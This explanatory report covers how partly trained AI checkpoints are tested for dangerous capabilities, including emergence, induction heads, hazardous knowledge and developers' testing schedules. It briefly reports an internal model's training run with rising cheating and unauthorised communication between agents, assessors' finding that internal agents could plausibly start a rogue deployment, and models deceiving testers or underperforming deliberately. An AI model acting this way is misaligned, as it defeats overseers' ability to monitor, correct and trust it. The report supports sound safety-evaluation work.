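# What partially trained AI models reveal about the dangerous capabilities of the finished model

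## What a training checkpoint is and what testing one can establish

A checkpoint is a copy of an AI model saved during training. The models in this report are large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to an input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps over weeks or months. Developers save the weights as they go, so a long run leaves a series of earlier versions of the model. Anyone with access to these checkpoints can load one and test it, during the run or long after it ends.

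Safety researchers care about checkpoints because some abilities could enable severe harm, and it is better to discover such an ability before the model is finished. But a partly trained model is hard to test. It may lack abilities that the final model (the version a developer uses or releases after all training) will have, or it may have them in a form that ordinary questions do not bring out. What a test can establish depends a good deal on when in training the checkpoint was saved.

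### What developers save, and why

The weights alone are enough to run a model and test it. To resume training, a developer also needs the state of the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at each step. The usual optimizers keep a running record for every weight, and that record takes up more space than the model itself. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. The weights took up 13 gigabytes and the optimizer state took up 82, with some tens of megabytes more for settings and bookkeeping. *LLMTailor* (2026) points out that merging weights with a tool that drops the optimizer state makes it impossible to recover the original run. An outside tester who receives only the weights can still test the model and train it further, but cannot reproduce how the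 developer's own run would have continued.

Crashes are the main reason to save often. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI) for 54 days, and by the count that Maurya and colleagues cite, something failed every 2.8 hours. But saving also takes time, so engineers have to balance the two. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 GPUs, gives the standard calculation. Let δ be the time one save takes, M the average time between failures and T the interval between saves. The run loses a share δ/T of its time to saving and a further T/(2M) to repeated work, because a crash comes on average halfway between two saves. The total loss is smallest when T = √(2δM). With the study's figure of 56.2 hours between failures, a save that took one minute would call for a checkpoint about every 82 minutes. The formula doesn't account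 for how fast a model's abilities change, so the saved checkpoints need not be the ones a safety tester would have chosen.

If the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) suddenly spikes, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and try again with different settings. They also compare checkpoints to see whether a change helped, and they sometimes branch, which means starting several runs from one checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released every intermediate checkpoint of its Olmo 3 models, ran two branches of the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, and then averaged their weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The branches scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a set of maths tests, and the merged model scored 69.7. Neither run produced the merged model on its own, so the checkpoints leading to a final model do not always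 form a single line.

### The stages of a run

Olmo 3 is a convenient guide to the stages because its makers published scores for each. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, here 5.5 trillion tokens long. A checkpoint from this stage continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam page. A few solved examples at the start of the prompt make an answer more likely. The checkpoint may hold a great deal of knowledge, but it has had little practice in following requests or completing long tasks. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained with little computing power can also score no better than chance on maths, code and multiple-choice tests. A chance score from an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of anything.

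Pretraining ends with annealing, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls towards zero and scores often jump. The Olmo team also changed the data at this point, moving to 100 billion tokens of selected text that was rich in maths and code and included some instructions and worked reasoning. They call this step midtraining. The better of the two branches rose from 48.4 to 66.8 on the maths tests after training on less than 2% more text. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from the new data and how much from the falling learning rate. Scores can also fall, as when the merged model's maths score dropped from 69.7 to 61.4 after a further stage of training on long documents. A checkpoint from these final stages still mostly continues text, but it answers questions far better than earlier ones and is close to the model that the rest of training starts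 from.

In that remainder, called post-training, the Olmo team trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. A checkpoint from after the example answers responds to requests in a recognisable way, and in this case reasons in writing before it replies. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-weight model scored 66.2 after the example answers, 70.7 after the pairs and 72.5 after RL. Another 21 days of RL raised the score to 78.1. The team stopped because it had run out of computing power, and Ettinger and colleagues note that performance had not yet levelled off. A model may therefore be called "final" because its developer decided to stop training, even if it was still improving.

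### Capability, threshold, elicitation and propensity

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts an ability as dangerous only when it weakens something that stands between a particular actor and a particular harm. In one biological study it describes, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI help made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work, so a test that stopped at the written protocol would have overstated the danger.

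Developers turn such judgements into policy by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of a model that can help people with a basic technical background create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Thresholds like this describe what could happen in the world, so someone has to argue from a model's test score to whether it has reached the threshold. The Forum treats that step as one of the hardest parts of assessment.

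Elicitation means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the most a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step considerably improved its performance, with no change to its weights. Late in training, refusals can also hide what a model knows, since one that declines to discuss viruses may still know a lot about them. Some developers therefore keep versions with fewer refusals just for testing.

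Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never tell one. Dangerous abilities and bad tendencies can also occur separately. An obedient model can help a criminal, and a model with no dangerous skills can ignore its instructions. A single success is enough to demonstrate an ability, but to measure a tendency, a tester has to observe how often a behaviour occurs across many different situations, including some in which the model has a real opportunity to misbehave. Shevlane and colleagues expected tests of propensity to be harder to build than tests of ability.

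### What a tester might want to know

Three questions about a checkpoint are easy to confuse: what it can do now, what the final model will be able to do, and what the history of the run reveals that the final model does not. An answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

Direct testing can show what a checkpoint can do now. If it breaks into a realistic test server without help, it has that ability, and the tester needs no theory of training to conclude this. Failure is harder to interpret because the tester may not have found the right prompt. It is informative only after the tester has tried hard to elicit the ability, and preferably when there are scores from other models at a comparable stage under the same conditions. A checkpoint's abilities matter even if it never becomes a product, because someone could steal the stored copy.

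No test of a single checkpoint, however thorough, can establish what the final model will be able to do. Forecasting that requires scores from a series of checkpoints, some knowledge of the training still to come, and a record of earlier runs in which someone compared predictions with results. Olmo 3, for example, improved sharply at maths when its team switched to data full of worked problems. A forecaster who had only the pretraining scores, and did not know the switch was coming, would have lacked the most useful fact. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum called it "challenging" to extrapolate final abilities from early training snapshots. An ability found at one checkpoint can also weaken in later stages of training.

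Other facts concern the whole training run, such as when a behaviour first appeared, which data or change of method came just before it, and whether later training removed it or only stopped it from showing in tests. Two runs could differ in these ways and still produce models with identical scores. To establish these facts, a reviewer would need dated checkpoints put through the same tests, together with the training data, logs of what the model wrote during training and a record of the developer's decisions. A review of all this is a training-run assessment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a partial example. After an internal research model had caused real harm, the company reviewed a run that contributed to it and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent as training went on. Tests of the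 finished model could have detected these behaviours, but could not have shown that they increased during training.

### Why testing before release may come too late

Much safety testing takes place shortly before a company releases a model to the public. This timing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, argues that powerful models are different because possessing one, or using it in-house, can put outsiders at risk. Thieves could steal the weights, which remain a target even if the company withdraws the product. Employees could misuse the model. AI agents, which are models that act on a computer with little supervision, could pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly while still in training. METR therefore asks developers to test for dangerous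 capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

Companies routinely use their newest models for their own research and coding, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of this use appeared to be absent. Rules introduced since then have gaps. California's SB 53 is meant to address loss of human control over advanced systems, but according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), an unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment lets some operational internal systems avoid all obligations. The OpenAI model behind the 2026 incident was never meant for release, so a test scheduled for just before release would never have taken place.

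How dangerous internal models already are is a separate question. The best public evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave assessors access to their most capable internal models. The assessors concluded, in the words of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that internal agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The finding is tentative, but it concerns models already in use at the time.

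The case for early testing is stronger for some dangers than for others. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires access to the model, and the Frontier Model Forum holds that developers can address it close to release. The Forum distinguishes this from autonomous action, the ability to deceive testers, and skills that a sophisticated adversary would steal the weights to get, all of which could do harm while the model is still being trained.

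In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed that developers test models throughout training. Developers would study smaller models for early warning signs before a large run, then test at regular intervals during it. If a result was worrying enough, they would pause, find the cause, and then change the training or settle for a weaker model. Large developers have since adopted capability thresholds, but in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still said that using nearby snapshots as evidence about a release candidate was "not yet reliable" and that testing during training needed more research. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is a prominent example of the proposal's most demanding step, pausing in response to a warning.

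## How abilities appear during a training run

During pretraining, a model's loss usually falls smoothly, fast at first and then slowly, but its scores on particular tasks can follow a quite different pattern. A model may do no better than guessing on exam questions for hundreds of billions of tokens and then begin to improve. A low score at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the next, unless the ability grows steadily enough for a few checkpoints to show roughly where it is heading.

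A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even when its abilities appear abruptly, because the loss is an average over text of every kind. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the overall loss curve into curves for individual examples and found many sudden gains that disappear in the average. If a model learns hundreds of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, the overall loss falls gradually, so a developer who watches only that loss will miss most of these gains.

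### The emergence dispute

The argument over sudden abilities began with finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, which included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of the meanings of words in context. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion weights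 and no such redesign.

These tasks are easy for today's leading models. The 2022 evidence applies to checkpoints only by analogy, because each point on the curves was a separate model. The dispute that followed is still useful for interpreting checkpoint scores.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. A test that gives credit only for a fully correct result measures p¹⁰, which stays near zero for much of p's rise.

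| Success per step (p) | Success on the ten-step task (p¹⁰) | Chance that 100 attempts include no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | under 0.1% |

The whole-task score rises by less than three percentage points as p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, but by almost eighty as p goes from 0.8 to 0.99. The last column shows that a small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a low but nonzero success rate will often score exactly zero.

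Both effects appeared in real models. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jumps became smooth curves. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the cases of emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two measures. Those measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading, mark each answer as either right or wrong.

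The formula is a simplification because errors in a real task are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but its curves resemble the published ones. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer even while their accuracy stayed flat. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to complete.

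For dangerous capabilities, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, because an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has usually not broken in. Danger can therefore rise rapidly even when a model improves smoothly on each step. But testers can measure that improvement before the rise, since success on single steps will be climbing while the whole-task score is still close to zero.

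### Loss thresholds

Scores on some tasks stay flat at first even under more lenient scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of English and Chinese questions. Scores on eight of the sets improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school maths problems in each language), all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes scored much the same at the same loss, so loss was a better guide to scores than size. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these models stayed close to chance on the same four sets.

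To check whether the scoring caused this pattern, Du's team replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The curve was still flat and then turned upwards at about the same loss. A second continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), began to improve earlier, but the team points out that this can happen without the model getting better at the task. The question format doesn't explain the pattern either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions much like MMLU's, rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that the tests differ in difficulty, because RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from many fields.

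The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to their models, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how the model divides text into tokens. Another developer would have to find its own threshold. Changing the training data during the run, such as the switch to maths-rich text near the end of Olmo 3's pretraining, would also invalidate the comparison.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On a test of adding longer numbers than those in training, their scores fell into separate clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. Near the point where an ability appears, chance can therefore decide whether a particular run acquires it. The average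 over many runs may rise smoothly even if each run either has the ability or lacks it, and the developer of a very large model usually has only one run to examine.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together, which is hard to explain by harsh scoring. Some skills develop more gradually. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), models learned to copy facts from the prompt in sharp steps, then learned to recognise identity elements and rule out wrong answers without a clear jump, apparently by building on the copying.

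It now seems clear that some reported jumps in ability came from the scoring method and that others reflect a real change in the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, offers a sensible standard for telling them apart. A claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears with a different metric, a different subset of the data and a different prompt, and if someone can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

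### The public checkpoint series

Developers of the leading commercial models keep their checkpoints private, so most public knowledge about the middle of a training run comes from a few open model families whose developers published these intermediate versions. Pythia, released in 2023 for this kind of study, includes models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each size has 154 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to 300 billion tokens of training. The OLMo series offers longer runs on newer data. OLMo 1B trained on about 3 trillion tokens, and the related OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, trained on about 5 trillion. Checkpoints were also published for OLMo-2 and Olmo 3.

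These series have gaps that limit what they can show about timing. The first public Pythia checkpoint comes after about 2 million tokens, but OLMo 1B's comes after 2 billion and OLMoE's after 20 billion, by which time some of the most interesting changes are over. Each configuration also typically has only one run, so the series can't show how much timing varies by chance. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that five Pythia models all gained the same copying ability at about 2.1 billion tokens, but they shared the same batch size and context length, so their agreement is little evidence about models trained in other ways. Pythia's public release also omits the optimizer states, so researchers reconstructing how the weights changed have to estimate part of each update.

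Even with these limits, a series of checkpoints contains information that finished models lack. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an earlier finding that a model's intermediate checkpoints predicted what it would finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models did. They argue that AI research should explain how training produces a behaviour, and they give three tests of progress: predicting a property before the run ends, intervening when a run goes wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired result. They say that predicting loss is routine, but predicting abilities and safety-relevant behaviour remains a goal.

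### Induction heads

The best understood abrupt change concerns a small mechanism for completing repeated patterns. Language models of the usual kind process text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines on, "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict the next word:

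1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now carries a trace of "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer gives most of its attention to the position with the matching trace, which is that of "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, and "Dursley" becomes a more likely next word.

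The mechanism also works on random tokens, so it applies a general rule rather than reproducing memorised phrases. It needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how induction heads formed in 34 models. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss), then stayed constant for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the later token about one and a half times the probability it gives the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came 1 to 2% of the way through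 the run. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve. An improvement in arithmetic, for example, would be far too small to see there.

The two changes could have coincided for some other reason, so the team tested this. When they altered the design so that even a one-layer model could match patterns this way, one-layer models gained in-context learning they had otherwise lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues present the heads' role there as a hypothesis.

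Solved examples in a prompt help only if the model can use earlier text to guide its answer. An early checkpoint may therefore score poorly on a test that includes such examples because it cannot yet learn from them.

The previous-token head forms before the induction head. In Pythia at 1.07 billion training tokens, Howe found a previous-token score about ten times its baseline, while induction was almost absent. By the next checkpoint, both induction and copying had risen sharply. The order was the same in two generations of OLMo. At OLMo-2's 1-billion-token checkpoint, the previous-token head was present but the copying ability was still missing. Because it forms first, the previous-token head is a candidate for forecasting when the copying ability will appear.

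*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares the timing in three models with about a billion active weights. For each model, the table gives the first sampled checkpoint with at least three clear induction heads and the first at which half of all heads were attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text.

| Model | Design | Total training tokens | Induction heads by | Half of heads are sinks by |
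|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | All weights active | 300 billion | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | All weights active | 3,048 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | 419 billion |

OLMoE's figure of 20 billion tokens is an upper limit, because no earlier checkpoint is public. The shape of a change can depend heavily on the model, as it did with attention sinks. In OLMo, their share rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the sample. In OLMoE, which trained on the same kind of data, it rose gradually. OLMo's rise could have been sudden or steady, because the sample has no checkpoint between those two.

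More complex skills can take several such changes. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) studied small models that had to infer a rule from examples, and found that they learned in multiple phases, each with its own circuit (a group of parts that work together).

### Changing circuits and fading abilities

An ability can persist while the parts responsible for it change. In Xu's three models, the induction heads at formation and those at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. Two of OLMoE's strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end. Removing individual heads' outputs showed that those that had become attention sinks no longer contributed to induction, but one that had shifted to detecting earlier occurrences of a token still did. Xu had only one run of each model, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance. Still,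 a monitor attached to one component early in a run could be measuring the wrong component later, so it needs to be paired with a behavioural test.

Abilities can also weaken during training. Howe reports that the smallest Pythia model largely acquired induction and then partly lost it, with its score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which in-context learning occurred only at an early stage of training, and findings that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. A test of the final model can therefore miss an ability that a stored earlier checkpoint still has.

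Models begin memorising text early in training and continually forget some of it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines sequences that Pythia models could reproduce at the end of training. It counts a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. In the one-billion-weight model, prediction loss on these sequences diverged from loss on comparison text in less than 1% of the run. By about 7% of the run, the model chose the right next token more than 80% of the time. Exact reproduction came later because it requires all 32 tokens to be right, just as completing a ten-step task requires every step to succeed.

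Eichin and colleagues found that text appearing more than five times in the training data tended to conflict with what the model was learning from other data, so training kept overwriting it until repetition restored it. Text that appeared five times or fewer met less interference and survived with little repetition. A rare document can therefore stay in a model's memory, but the study doesn't show how often this happens, because they picked sequences they already knew the final model had memorised.

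### Hazardous knowledge during pretraining

Evidence on dangerous knowledge is less direct. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then annealed them on 50 billion tokens of selected text. They measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that relate to biological threats but are not themselves harmful. The test is a proxy, since knowing these facts is far from enough to make a weapon.

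The team trained the models only until they reached 50% on this test. Guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so a score of 50% alone is poor evidence of knowledge. O'Brien's team therefore made a stricter version by removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Another version, with 1,076 questions, presents each answer to the model separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. This version is attractive for early checkpoints because a model can't gain points by comparing the choices.

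In the main experiment, a filter removed documents that contained listed biological terms, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in annealing. Models trained on the remaining text scored at chance when they had to judge each answer separately, with no apparent loss of general knowledge. They were also resistant to learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it well.

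A checkpoint's knowledge of such subjects thus depends heavily on which documents it has already been trained on. If a developer saves its biology-rich text for annealing, testing a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may greatly underestimate the finished model's knowledge. Testing a checkpoint without reference material can also underestimate what it could do with a search tool, because it may be able to use dangerous information it has not memorised.

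The main results of O'Brien and colleagues compare finished models, so they do not show how the unfiltered model reached 50%. Its score could have climbed steadily from early in pretraining, stayed at chance until the loss fell far enough, as Du's models did on MMLU, or jumped during annealing. A mid-run score would give testers useful warning if the climb was steady, but might give almost none in the other two cases. The team released checkpoints from before annealing, so others can measure at least the change during annealing.

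The public series are even less useful for long tasks such as a complete cyberattack. Most of the training studies described here used models with fewer than ten billion weights, which are too weak to show how such an ability develops. In larger models, much of the ability may come from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

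## Deciding when to test and which checkpoints to keep

A thorough test of a checkpoint takes days or weeks, and training usually continues in the meantime, so the result describes an earlier version of the model. A testing schedule therefore has to allow for both the gap between tests and the time each test takes. How much margin it needs depends on how fast an ability might grow. Developers have tried to measure that growth in computation and in calendar time. More recently, they have tied tests to events, such as the end of a training stage.

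### Effective compute and the safety buffer

Models generally improve with more training computation, but also with better methods, which can achieve the same result with much less computation. Developers can therefore space tests by effective compute, which multiplies the growth in computation by the gain in efficiency. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company that uses three times the computation and methods three times as efficient raises its effective compute ninefold.

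The safety buffer is the gap between the capability threshold and the lower level at which a test raises the alarm. Suppose a developer tests a model each time its effective compute has grown by a factor of k, and effective compute grows by a further factor of d while testers work and managers decide. A model that is just below the alarm level at one test can have k times as much effective compute at the next, and k × d times as much before anyone acts. The alarm level must therefore be at least a factor of k × d below the threshold. With k = 4 and d = 1.5, the buffer must be at least sixfold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, combined tests at every fourfold increase with a buffer of about sixfold, so that training could continue during the tests.

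The buffer is a multiple of compute, but the alarm is a test score, so the developer has to know what a model typically scores when it has a sixth of the effective compute it needs to reach the threshold. The developer can estimate this from earlier models if the ability grows steadily. If the score stays at chance until shortly before the threshold, no alarm level will work, and the developer needs a different test, such as one that scores the individual steps of a long task.

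### How company rules have changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months, whichever came sooner, even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, called for tests at every twofold rise. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It also planned "early warning evaluations", with pass marks low enough to flag a capability threshold that a model might reach before the next round of tests.

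METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the policies covered the timing or frequency of tests, and the table lists seven of them.

| Developer | When it tests (policies as of December 2025) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Preliminary checks, then a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
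| OpenAI | Before any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, including major agents for in-house use; at a checkpoint during development if forecasts point to severe risk before release |
| Google DeepMind | Before the first external release and for later versions with meaningful new abilities; automated tests at points such as the end of pretraining or post-training |
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before deployment, then at least every six months |
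| Amazon | During training and before deployment |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint, with further tests if it performs well enough |
| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance |

Of the three early rules, only Anthropic's still used a multiple of effective compute, and its time limit had grown from three months to six. Anthropic measured fine-tuning progress in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had moved to rules based on events. These are easier to apply because nobody has to estimate ability from compute, but many of the events happen late. OpenAI's provision for checkpoints during development covers a research model it never plans to deploy only if its own forecasts already point to danger.

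Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe.

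The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, which assess a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on review before internal deployment and on unreleased models. In the current version of the policy, 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument instead. This gives assessors more freedom to use the best evidence, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fourfold rule because someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

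### A worked example

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer sets a threshold at 40-hour tasks. The table shows how low the alarm must be set for different gaps between tests, and how much lower it must be if a full assessment then takes another four weeks.

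| Gap between tests | Growth over the gap | Alarm level | Alarm level with a four-week assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 33 hours | 28 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours | 19 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours | 11 hours |

A developer that tests every six months would have to treat a model as possibly dangerous once it can do tasks about a quarter as long as the ones the developer worries about. Testing more often lets the developer set this threshold higher, which means fewer false alarms, but even monthly tests need a safety margin because the assessment takes time.

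The table is based on growth between successive models, not within one training run. It can help set the longest acceptable time between full assessments of a company's best model, but not how far apart to test checkpoints in a run. Abilities can rise much faster within a run, as Olmo 3's maths score did during annealing. METR's trend also comes largely from software tasks, so a dangerous ability in another field could grow at a different speed.

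The trend may also change. If the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month gap would allow eightfold growth, and a buffer designed for 3.2-fold growth would be far too small. A schedule based on effective compute partly adjusts to faster progress. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. If progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic's policy treats as 81-fold growth in a year, the same rise would take less than four months. But a compute rule protects only against progress that the company's estimate of effective compute captures, so a prudent schedule also sets a calendar limit.

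### Trigger points in the European code

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, includes this mixture of triggers. According to the text METR reproduces, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training computation or stage of development, or by changes in who has access to the model, how much computation it uses to answer, or which tools and permissions it has.

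If the light tests or reports of serious incidents raise concerns, signatories broaden or deepen the assessment, up to a full review of the risks. They must in any case complete a full review before placing the model on the market, and repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. For their most capable models on the market, they send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

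The Code doesn't specify a multiple of compute or a number of weeks between trigger points during development, so two developers could follow very different schedules and both comply. It does include something like a safety buffer, because signatories must define at least one measurable tier of risk that the model has not yet reached and must act when they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This would be hard to foresee without tests during training.

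California's SB 53 mostly sets a schedule for reporting. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Cheap tests often, full assessments rarely

Most of these schemes combine a quick set of automated tests with a slower expert assessment. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparing a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days. Testing whether the model removes a specific obstacle to causing harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating most of an attack, with novices working with and without the model, takes so many resources that the Forum suggests doing it periodically rather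 than for every model.

Outside guidance allows more time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU Code's statement that at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most kinds of evaluation. It also notes that METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on active testing. A developer could not spend that long on each of dozens of checkpoints in every training run.

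The battery is meant to show which checkpoints need longer testing. For early checkpoints, the Forum suggests measuring perplexity, a score based on loss, on scientific or technical text, because it can show progress before the model answers questions well. Later the battery can include benchmark questions and tasks of increasing difficulty, with partial credit for unfinished work. The tests must be hard enough that the new model won't reach the maximum score, or the battery will miss further improvement. They should also be easier than the dangerous task, so that a model passes them first.

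A battery will sometimes raise the alarm for no good reason. Each false alarm costs the developer a few weeks of expert work, whereas a missed warning could mean passing a threshold without safeguards. It therefore makes sense to set the alarm low, and lower still if nobody knows how well the cheap score predicts the dangerous ability. A full assessment should follow if any of these things happens:

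- A score passes a level that the developer fixed in advance, or rises much faster than it did for earlier models.
- A score is unexpectedly low. The Forum notes that the test setup may be faulty, or that the model may be underperforming deliberately.
- The model gains something the battery doesn't measure, such as the ability to operate a computer, even if its other scores are ordinary.
- Training enters a stage that could change abilities quickly, such as annealing or reinforcement learning, or the developer adds a large body of relevant data.
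- The company is about to let employees or AI agents use the checkpoint in their work.
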